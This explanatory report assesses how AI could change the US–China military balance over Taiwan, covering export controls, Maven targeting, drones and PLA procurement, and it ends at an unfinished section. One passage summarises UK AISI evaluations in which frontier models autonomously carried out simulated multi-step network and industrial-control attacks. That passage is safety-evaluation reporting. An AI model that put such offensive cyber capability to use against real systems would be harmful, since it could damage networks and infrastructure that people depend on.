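# How AI could shift the US–China military balance: chips, export controls and the risk of war

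## What is the US–China military balance, and where does AI enter it?

The United States and China have the two largest military budgets in the world. The military balance between them is a judgement about how their forces would fare against each other. That judgement only makes sense for a particular war, because the outcome depends on who attacks, where, with how much warning, and what each side needs to achieve. Adding up everything the two countries own is therefore a poor guide. An American tank brigade in Texas, for example, would be of little use in the first month of a fight at sea off Asia.

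Many officials and researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to shift this balance. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. One aim, according to *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), is to keep the chips from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The reasoning is that chips affect AI models, models affect weapons, and weapons affect the risk of war. This is easier to judge by starting with the war that planners have in mind and what would decide it if neither side had AI.

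### The Taiwan scenario

That war is usually one over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. In the preface to its latest report on Chinese forces, reprinted by Small Wars Journal in *Report to Congress on Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic* (2025), the Pentagon wrote that China's military focus is the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula with Taiwan in the middle. The stated American aim is to stop any country from dominating the region, and not to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China", in the Pentagon's words as the Washington Examiner quoted them in *Pentagon's annual report on China prioritizes 'deterrence' over 'confrontation'*. That aim is modest compared with the Cold War. By that standard, the balance is good enough for Washington if China cannot expect to win.

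An invasion would be harder for China. The PLA would have to carry tens of thousands of troops across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, land them, and supply them for weeks while Taiwanese and perhaps American missiles sank the ships. The defenders would only need to make the sea unusable, not control it themselves. US intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that American intervention would raise the risk of an invasion failing, according to FAPA (2026), a Taiwanese-American advocacy group.

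A blockade would reverse much of this. Chinese ships and aircraft would stop trade with Taiwan, which imports nearly all its fuel, and the United States would have to choose between escorting convoys under fire and letting the island's supplies run down. In a quarantine, the milder version, China's coast guard would inspect or turn back merchant ships and call it law enforcement. The forces are the same as in an invasion, but the Americans may now have to shoot first.

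China has been preparing for both. In 2024 it tested "essential components" of its invasion options, including strikes on US forces in the Pacific and the closing of ports, according to the Pentagon, as quoted by Breaking Defense (2025). The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, judges in *Taiwan* (2025) that large amphibious ships and mobile piers now let China blockade or invade with little warning. US and Taiwanese officers told the Commission that a blockade could start within "a matter of hours", though the Commission saw no sign of an imminent attack (Taipei Times, 2025).

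A year later, the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, put more weight on the options short of invasion. The Commission warned that the next 24 months could shape relations across the strait for years, and that the risk of a quarantine or blockade will rise if Beijing loses faith in political pressure. In *九合一選舉前美國報告示警 兩岸關係進入關鍵24個月* (2026), the Taiwanese outlet UDN reported the chairman's explanation of the figure, which is that Xi Jinping, China's leader, has told the PLA to be ready by 2027 and Taiwan elects a president in 2028. The 24 months are therefore based on deadlines and elections, not on an intercepted plan.

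### The forces without AI

Distance favours China, whose bases lie just across the strait from Taiwan. The nearest large US air base, Kadena on the Japanese island of Okinawa, is roughly 600 kilometres from Taiwan; Guam is about 2,700 kilometres away and Hawaii more than 8,000.

China's missiles add to the problem of distance because they threaten the few bases from which American aircraft can fly, where the runways are fixed and their locations known. The 2024 edition of the Pentagon's report estimated that China had about 900 short-range, 1,300 medium-range and 500 intermediate-range ballistic missiles. The intermediate-range missiles can reach Guam.

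China also has more ships. The Pentagon put the Chinese navy at more than 370 ships and submarines in that same edition, while the US Navy has just under 300. American ships are larger on average and carry more missiles, but they have to cover the whole world. China's lead in shipbuilding is far wider. A US Navy intelligence briefing that became public in 2023 put China's shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times America's, though most of that capacity is commercial. This would hardly matter in a three-week war, but could decide which side can replace its losses in a war lasting three years.

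China has a smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States, but it is growing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Pentagon now puts China's stockpile in the low 600s and its production below the roughly 100 warheads a year estimated since 2020, and that Beijing has "no appetite" for arms control talks. A month earlier, the USCC had reported faster growth, of 20 per cent in a year, and roughly 350 new missile silos, according to Fox News (2025). The accounts probably differ because the USCC was still counting the earlier jump from about 500 warheads to about 600. The Pentagon still expects China to aim for 1,000 by 2030. The United States has around 3,700, but deterrence depends less on totals than on second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

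Beijing sees US allies as a constraint on China, according to a Pentagon judgement quoted by the Heritage Foundation. Japan matters most because it hosts the US air base at Kadena. The USCC found that Beijing read Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks in parliament about a Taiwan war as a possible step towards Japanese military support for the island, and responded with diplomatic and economic pressure, according to Jiji Press' *China Diversifying Pressure on Japan over Taiwan* (2026).

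American willingness to fight is just as hard to measure. President Trump called Taiwan a "very good bargaining chip" in a television interview in May. In *A Recipe for Disaster in Taiwan*, Lissner and Rapp-Hooper treat the remark as part of Washington's wider retreat from the island. They think Beijing would be wrong to rely on that retreat, because American interests in Taiwan are growing. The Commission has warned that the administration's delays in selling arms to Taiwan weaken deterrence, as Jiji Press reported in *中国、対日圧力を多角化* (2026).

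These comparisons don't add up to a single score, and the figures come from interested parties. The Pentagon asks Congress for money to meet the Chinese threat, and Congress created the USCC to look for risks in the relationship with China. The latest full survey from the U.S. Department of Defense, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), covers events only to the start of 2025, as The Tribune pointed out in *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026). Chinese state media reject these assessments altogether. The Global Times article *USCC's Arrogant Report Lacks Ability to Understand China and the World* (2025) accused the Commission of treating normal development as a security threat and quoted an expert who called its 2025 report a "highly politicized document". These objections are a fair warning about tone and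 guesses at intent, but they don't disprove the existence of the ships and silos.

China's military also shows signs of weakness, since Xi has purged much of its leadership. In *Latest Pentagon Report*, the naval analyst Erickson (2026) takes the Pentagon's main theme to be that the purges are extensive but the PLA is still moving towards its 2027 goal. Gertz, in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, reports that the USCC reached much the same view in November 2026 and added that the purges have concentrated authority over war in Xi's hands to a degree China has not seen since Mao.

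Xi announced the 2027 goal in October 2020, two years before the first broad US chip controls and before ChatGPT. Rapp-Hooper (2026), in *PRC Coercive Innovation in the Face of Taiwan's Resilience*, told a House committee that China enlarged its exercises around Taiwan and its standing presence there over roughly the same period. China would be a major military rival even without large AI models. The dispute is over how much AI adds to forces like these, and how soon. Timing matters because a warship takes years to build, while AI developers replace their best models within months. AI cannot change the distance between Guam and Taiwan, but it might change how quickly a given stock of missiles finds its targets.

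### Chips, compute and models

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Developers train a model by exposing it to huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting the weights until its predictions improve. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or find a vehicle in a satellite photograph. Training and inference both need compute, the processing power provided by chips, which depends on their number and quality. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the largest runs take more than 10<sup>26</sup>.

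Training a leading model takes an enormous concentration of chips for a few months. Inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and it requires more chips as the number of users grows. A country could therefore obtain an excellent model without training it and still lack the chips to run it on a large scale.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. The term has no technical threshold, as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni notes in GeekWire, so a frontier model may be ordinary a year later. Some companies keep their models' weights private and sell access, while others release open-weight models, which anyone, including armed forces, may download and run. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a USCC staff paper, and by March 2026 outside developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's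 Qwen models. Another way to get a good model is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This saves compute, but the copy usually remains weaker than the original, according to the USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026).

An AI chip is a processor that does a great many calculations at once. Making the best ones depends on a few firms, which is why governments see them as a point of leverage:

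- **ASML**, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Any matter absorbs this light, even air, so the machines work in a near-perfect vacuum. Factories cannot convert older machines to do the job, because the optics and the light source are entirely different.
- **TSMC**, in Taiwan, is the largest contract manufacturer of chips. It makes them for Nvidia, AMD, Apple and others that design chips but leave the manufacturing to someone else.
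- **SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron** make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Without it a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data.
- **Nvidia**, in California, designs the leading AI chips. Its CUDA software, which lets developers run thousands of chips together, has become the usual standard, so a customer who leaves Nvidia has to rework software as well as buy different hardware.

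These positions took decades to build, and a rival cannot overcome them in a year or two just by spending money. But controlling a chokepoint in the supply of new chips gives less leverage over chips that a country already owns or rents in someone else's data centre.

### From chips to war

The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) states the optimistic version of the argument, that whichever country takes the lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor". Linking chip production to war requires at least four separate claims, and they fail in different ways.

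The first link is that advanced chips produce stronger models. More compute does generally lead to better AI, but restricting China's access to chips won't hold it back if Chinese firms get their compute elsewhere, by making chips, smuggling them or renting them abroad. It also won't work if distillation or cleverer methods let those firms do nearly as well with much less compute.

The second claim, that stronger models give an armed force better tools, is uncertain. The military may get most of its benefit from small, specialised systems that run on modest hardware, in which case having the most advanced models would matter little. A force may also have a strong model but fail to use it because it lacks good data, trained people or commanders who trust the model.

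Better tools then have to shift the balance in an actual scenario, which could be hard in a conflict over Taiwan. Software that finds every ship in the strait is of little use to a side that has run out of missiles. A lead may also be too short to exploit if the other side copies the tool before anyone has equipped a fleet with it.

The last claim is that a fast shift in the balance makes war more likely. An American lead might deter Beijing, or it might persuade Beijing to act before the lead grows. A Chinese lead could affect Washington in either way. Nuclear weapons could keep a shift from raising the risk of war by making war too destructive at any balance of other forces. Secrecy could also do so, since leaders do not react to a shift they cannot see.

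These four claims are less likely to all be true than each one seems on its own. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being right and they were independent, all four would hold about 41 per cent of the time. The numbers are only illustrative, and the claims aren't really independent, because an AI powerful enough to transform warfare would make the last three more likely together. AI also enters the military balance through its hardware, regardless of what the models can do. American AI depends on factories in Taiwan, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* stresses, so a war would also put the chips at risk.

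### Who argues what

Those who want tight controls accept most of the chain of reasoning. According to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, says that Chinese companies buy what US rules allow and steal the rest, at every level from chips to models. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, ties the rivalry directly to military supremacy. Dario Amodei also wants tighter controls, which would hold back Chinese laboratories that compete with his AI company, Anthropic.

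Nvidia is the leading advocate of continued chip sales to China and has the most money at stake. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that a ban gives the Chinese market to Huawei, the main domestic chipmaker, and that America is better off if Chinese developers keep using American chips and software. Supporters of this view can want the United States to win the AI race as much as anyone does, but they think it will win by supplying the technology.

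Other analysts doubt that a lead in AI models would decide much. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) describes five separate races, including building the most advanced AI and adopting it militarily. He borrows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's idea that developing advanced AI only begins the longer work of putting it to use, and adds that a country that handles AI accidents better could overtake the early leader. He is writing about national advantage in general, so his argument applies to warfare only by extension. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* similarly criticises Washington's fixation on chips, cloud computing and models.

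In April 2025 Xi called for self-reliance in AI, with an "independent and controllable" system of hardware and software. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, links this turn to US pressure. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI they can apply across the economy more than they want artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The government rejects American accusations of illicit distillation as unfounded. By November 2026 it had also proposed rules to restrict exports of Chinese frontier models, according to a bulletin from the USCC.

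## How does AI turn into military strength?

AI strengthens a military when it relieves a shortage that was holding the force back, such as too few analysts to search drone footage or too few pilots to fly more aircraft. Another shortage, such as a lack of missiles, then limits the force.

RAND researchers have tried to work out whom military AI helps. Burdette (2026) and six co-authors developed a 2025 working paper, *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?*, into *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which divides war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They call their answers preliminary, which is fair because no two advanced militaries have yet fought each other with AI.

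### Finding targets

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Analysts used to do much of the early work by going through drone video frame by frame. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to have software pick out objects of interest. The project has since grown into the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications, matches targets with available weapons and presents a commander with options. Staff can ask it questions in ordinary language, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). A person still makes the final decision to strike.

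The American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is Maven's largest test so far. With Maven's help, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that was ten times what was possible before the system existed. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air defence sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

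Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, called the opening attack nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 air assault on Iraq, as Manson (2026) reported in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*. The United States mounted that earlier assault without Maven. If Cooper's comparison and the tenfold figure are both roughly right, AI more likely multiplied the number of targets that staff could prepare in a day, and did not increase the number of strikes tenfold.

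Estimates of the labour saved vary widely. About 20 people now do in hours what once took 2,000 analysts several weeks, according to American press reports relayed by Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*. Palantir's chief technology officer, who has a commercial interest, said that preparing a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that the equivalent work took one person two weeks in 2026, according to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw. A large saving is believable, but its size is hard to judge from outside because the Pentagon and Palantir have declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war.

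CSIS estimated that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to Newsmax. The Washington Post had reported that Maven could process 5,000 a day once it included large language models, according to Rudaw. On those numbers, the software could supply targets at least ten times as fast as US forces were striking them, so the limit had become aircraft, munitions or the number of targets worth hitting.

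The strikes didn't settle the war either. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. China would also be a harder opponent than Iran, because it could launch much larger attacks on the satellites, bases and data links that a system like Maven relies on. Most military AI needs a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet.

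Faster targeting does not correct bad data. On the first day of the Iran war, an American cruise missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, many of them children. Money.bg reported that preliminary Pentagon findings traced the strike to outdated coordinates; the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) describes Minab as a case where people blamed AI without evidence that it was used. Still, an AI system given the same coordinates would have made the same mistake, and a busy operator might not have questioned it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm.

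### Hiding from AI

As one side gets better at finding enemy forces, the other has more reason to get better at hiding them. The RAND paper predicts that armed forces will build what it calls "fog of war machines", an idea that had appeared earlier in War on the Rocks, a military affairs magazine. These AI systems would plan deception. They would time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, generate false radio traffic, direct large numbers of decoys and occasionally reveal a real unit to add to the confusion. Armies have done all this before, but irregularly, and often thanks to a few talented amateurs.

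There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the finder must win. Combining the reports of many sensors into one picture is an NP-hard problem, which means no known method is sure to solve every case exactly in a practical time as the number of reports grows. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* reports that RAND researchers concluded more processing power can't guarantee an answer soon enough to matter. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and an approximate picture is often good enough to aim a missile. A stronger objection to perfect surveillance is that no computer can analyse information its sensors never collected.

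In a war over Taiwan, better detection through AI would probably have different effects on land and at sea. A truck-mounted missile launcher can hide in a tunnel or among civilian lorries. An invasion fleet crossing the strait has far fewer places to hide, so better detection should help the defenders. It should also help China locate American warships, though those ships have a whole ocean to move in.

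### Cheap drones in large numbers

An aircraft with no pilot on board needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, so designers can make it smaller and cheaper. Its owner can also store it for years, like a missile, instead of flying it constantly to keep a pilot in practice. AI matters here because someone or something still has to fly the aircraft, and an armed force can't train ten thousand pilots quickly.

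Ukraine offers the most evidence on cheap drones. Watling and Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming is a major cause, because most of these drones have a human pilot who needs a radio link.

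AI can steer a drone when the link to its pilot fails. In a 2025 CSIS study of autonomous warfare in Ukraine, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A crew that once needed eight or nine drones to hit a target would then need one or two. Her Ukrainian sources may have described their better results. This software runs on a small chip inside the drone and does not require a frontier model.

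Drones have made attacking harder in Ukraine. Soldiers now walk for miles to the front because vehicles attract drones, according to an account in CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*. RAND researchers who studied the war found that constant surveillance and long-range weapons together put particular strain on attackers when neither side controls the air.

#### Lanchester's square law

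During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of why numbers matter so much. Suppose that side A has *A* units and side B has *B* units, and that each unit destroys enemies at a rate *a* or *b*. Losses then follow two equations:

dA/dt = −bB  
dB/dt = −aA

Each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. If the two sides have A and B units, with effectiveness a and b, it follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight, so the side with the larger product of effectiveness and number squared will win. Number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

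If 100 aircraft fight 200 equally good ones, the strengths of the two forces are 100² = 10,000 and 200² = 40,000. The larger force wins with about 173 aircraft left, the square root of the difference. For a draw, each of the 100 would have to be four times as effective as each of the 200. A force outnumbered three to one would need aircraft nine times as effective.

The RAND paper tests this on a real mismatch between Germany's Me 262 jet and the American P-51 Mustang in 1945. The jet was about nine times as lethal, so three Mustangs for every jet would have been enough to match it. The paper considers a much larger advantage in lethality unlikely against a capable modern rival. In its modern example, 950 simple drones fight 300 aircraft that are each nine times as effective. Squaring each side's numbers and multiplying by effectiveness gives the drones a strength of 902,500 and the aircraft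 810,000. The drones win, though only about 300 survive.

Their argument also depends on price. They estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as an uncrewed fighter similar to the American XQ-58 would. If the 300 better aircraft cost as much as J-20s, the 950 drones would cost about a third less. At equal budgets, each expensive aircraft would have to be 22 times as effective as a drone (4.7 squared) to break even. Quantity therefore has a large advantage in the model, as long as the cheap aircraft stay cheap.

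Lanchester's square law assumes that every unit can see and shoot at every enemy, and that it switches to a new target as soon as it destroys one. Real forces often can't do this. If they fire blindly into an area, or meet one at a time in a narrow passage, their strength grows roughly in proportion to their numbers rather than to the square of their numbers. The law also fails when one side can shoot from beyond the other's range, because the outranged side inflicts no losses however many units it has. Lanchester's equations assume continuous fire, but ships and aircraft fire missiles in salvos and then run out. The equations also leave out surprise, surrender and reinforcements.

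Range is the largest of these problems around Taiwan. Many of the small drones used in Ukraine fly only tens of kilometres, less than the width of the strait. Taiwan could use them against troops on its beaches, but American forces coming from Okinawa or Guam would need much larger drones, and cost rises with range. The US Air Force may also undo the saving by adding expensive features. CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* records doubts about how serious the service is about autonomous aircraft. China, which makes most of the world's small commercial drones, could gain more than the United States from any shift towards quantity.

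### Command and logistics

Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the Pentagon mostly uses AI to predict repairs, run logistics and move supplies. Such tools can still add fighting power. Suppose an air force owns 100 fighters and can fly 60 on a given day. If better forecasts of worn parts raise that to 70, the force can fly ten more aircraft without buying any, and by Lanchester's formula its strength rises by 36 per cent. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise links logistics software to combat readiness and not only to savings. But the spare parts have to be available, and a model trained on peacetime wear will be poor at predicting battle damage.

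AI can also shorten planning. During the Iran war, Maven and Anthropic's AI model Claude turned weeks of battle planning into a nearly real-time process, according to Washington Post reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*.

The RAND researchers think armed forces will keep to mission command, under which senior officers set the aim and local units choose how to achieve it. They don't expect AI to lead to a single headquarters directing an entire war, or to every drone and platoon deciding for itself, because knowledge is spread out. A ship's crew may know that its radar has failed, for instance, while headquarters knows that a second enemy group is approaching. A more capable computer at either end would still lack the information held at the other, especially when jamming cuts the link between them. Well-trained junior officers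 would therefore remain valuable.

### Cyber attack and defence

In a war over Taiwan, either side might use cyber attacks to disrupt communications, delay supplies or blind sensors in the first hours. Past cyber operations have mostly had smaller effects. Michael Sulmeyer attributes this mainly to a shortage of top experts, which he expects AI to ease (Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*). AI-assisted cyber attacks depend more directly on frontier models than drones do.

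The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far such models can get on their own. It built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

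A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the first network in 6 of 10 runs. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in 3 of 10 runs. With so few runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, so the improvement on the first network could be luck. The newer model's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress.

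In shorter tests, AISI found in February that the length of task a model could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both new models then beat that trend. They did too well for the tests to measure them properly, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more.

These tests were easier than a wartime attack would be. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, and gaining that access is often a large part of the work. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. A military planner would also worry about things such simulations don't address, such as whether the enemy will patch the flaw before the war, how long the damage will last, and whether it will come at the right moment for the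 forces that depend on it.

Defenders can use the same models. At present an attacker needs to find only one flaw, so a defender has to protect everything. The RAND researchers think AI could reverse this by helping programmers write software with far fewer flaws, although the AI systems that guard a network would become targets. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review of the research, leaves open which side will gain. The answer may change over time. Attackers probably benefit first, because they can use a new model at once, while armed forces keep old software in service for decades.

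### Designing and producing weapons

AI might also help a country develop its next weapons sooner. Engineers can use it to write control software, search for new materials and simulate thousands of designs before building one. Researchers at OpenAI, which has a stake in the matter, expect AI to affect security in three areas, one of which is the resources behind national power (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026, *AI and International Security*). There is much less public evidence that AI speeds up weapons development than that it helps with targeting or cyber attacks.

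Design takes up only part of the time needed to field a weapon. If a missile takes ten years to reach the troops and three of those are spent on design, halving design time saves eighteen months. The other seven years are spent on testing, setting up factories and suppliers, and training. AI may shorten some of those steps too, but explosives still need chemical plants and ships still need dockyards, where China has its greatest lead. The gains should come soonest in drones and software, which engineers can change within weeks of seeing how they perform. Much larger effects would require AI that speeds up its own development, or robots that build factories.

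### How fast armed forces adopt AI

Historians and political scientists have often found that inventing a military technology matters less than learning to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz explains adoption by how much money and organisational change an innovation requires. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both, because a navy had to pay for the ships and build a new kind of fleet around pilots, so few countries mastered them. When an innovation is cheap but upsets careers and habits, as is roughly the case with drones, a newer force may adopt it before a richer one with more to lose.

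In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, whose ideas Jackson draws on, argues that technologies with uses across a whole economy, such as electricity, raise a country's power over decades, and that the country that spreads them most widely wins. In his account, the United States overtook its rivals in the late nineteenth century mainly because it had many ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use, not because it made the most important inventions. If AI follows this pattern, having the best model a few months before a rival will matter little.

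*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that businesses succeed with AI partly because their institutions provide favourable conditions, which may be missing in war. A delivery company can learn from millions of similar journeys, but an armed force has few wars to learn from and an enemy trying to mislead it. Aaron Estes, a former US defence official, told The Cipher Brief that most of the Pentagon's AI programmes get stuck between prototype and trusted use because they lack clean data, clear authority and connections to old systems.

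The counterargument is that software spreads faster than ships, since copying a program costs almost nothing and an update can reach every user overnight. Maven offers evidence of both slow and fast adoption. It took almost nine years to go from a small trial to use on the opening day of a major war, but language models became central to it within a few years of ChatGPT's release.

Software can also be hard to remove. Just before the war, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on using the model for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Money.bg reported that the Pentagon kept using Claude in Maven because it relied on the model too heavily to drop it mid-campaign. Connecting AI to an armed force's data, weapons and habits for the first time is the slow part of adoption. A force that has done this can put a better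 model to use within months, while one that hasn't may wait years, even if its country builds the world's best models.

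## Which armed forces are putting AI to use faster?

The United States is ahead in using AI to choose targets and plan strikes, because American staff have used it for both in a major war. Outsiders know of no comparable Chinese system in service. But the PLA is experimenting widely, and Chinese factories can build small drones in numbers no other country can match. Most of the public evidence about China concerns what the PLA wants to buy, so it doesn't show whether those weapons would work in battle.

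### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers divide the PLA's modernisation into three stages. Mechanization gave the PLA tanks, ships and aircraft, and informatization connects them through networks and data. Intelligentization, the newest stage, builds AI into weapons, targeting, command and logistics. Xi Jinping called for faster intelligentization at the 2017 Communist Party congress, and the government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". The Pentagon concludes that China expects AI to bring the next revolution in military affairs, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

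AI fits an older Chinese idea about how to beat a strong enemy, which the PLA calls system destruction warfare. The PLA would try to paralyse the other side by hitting the sensors, data links and headquarters that hold its forces together. In a war over Taiwan, it could blind satellites and cut communications to stop American ships from acting together, without having to sink them all. AI would sort through data to find the weak points and pass them quickly to the units that can strike them.

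China's state-owned arms companies have struggled to develop this kind of technology, so the PLA also looks to civilian firms and universities, under a policy called military–civil fusion. Beijing offers technology companies subsidies and tax breaks to adapt civilian products for military use, according to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, a summary of an article by researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre.

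CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found that they went to 1,560 organisations. Only 338 of these won more than once, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*, so almost four in five had a single contract. The PLA has clearly reached beyond its usual suppliers, but it is harder to tell whether it can turn so many small suppliers into a few reliable systems.

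### What the PLA wants to buy

The best public source on Chinese plans is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET study of tenders, the notices in which PLA units invite companies to bid. It covers more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to pick these out of a larger set, and the model also translated them. They then read a large share themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese originals.

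Much of what the PLA asked for would counter American strengths. Many requests were for software to recognise submarines from sonar data; American submarines would be among the worst threats to an invasion fleet. Other units wanted algorithms to calculate satellites' orbits or jam their signals. One tender described a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another called for a deepfake system that would gather material in at least ten languages and replace people's faces in videos.

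The PLA also wants software to help commanders make decisions. Some systems would combine data from many sensors to track a target. Others would use news and social media from around the world to predict unrest or political crises, which is far more ambitious and probably much less reliable.

Most of the budgets were small, and many tenders gave suppliers only three to six months. The researchers take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes, some of which it probably expects to fail. That's a sensible way to learn about a new technology. But many tenders also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out some of the start-ups that military–civil fusion is meant to attract.

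The figure of 9,000 includes data storage, virtual reality and smart manufacturing, which the researchers counted as AI-related, and they could not always tell whether a space "algorithm" involved AI. They found no requests for major weapons systems, and the data exclude secret programmes. Outsiders can't easily check the work because the tenders are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents. Probasco and colleagues say that tenders do not show whether a product worked or whether the PLA adopted it.

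#### Nvidia chips

The USCC drew on CSET's research in its 2026 report. The Commission wrote that China is trying to evade export controls to get the chips that "underpin its intelligentization drive", according to *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (AsiaOne, 2026) links this demand to the weakness of Chinese-made processors.

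The Commission's main evidence appears to be McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 CSET article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, so the two should not count as separate confirmations. The article gives examples from hundreds of tenders for American-designed hardware. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. It wanted them to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures, meaning how objects look to radar and heat sensors. In July 2024 another unit tried to rent computing time and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

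Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers, enough for a laboratory to do useful work, but developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't judge how many American chips the PLA uses, and that many tenders require Chinese technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. The tenders show that some units are willing to take that risk, but they don't show that the PLA as a whole depends on Nvidia.

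A separate study for the data company WireScreen, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), supports the basic finding. Costello examined more than 3,800 procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. PLA units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of the requests were for the A100 or A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. The period starts before the controls did, so some of those requests were for chips that were still legal to sell.

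#### DeepSeek and other Chinese models

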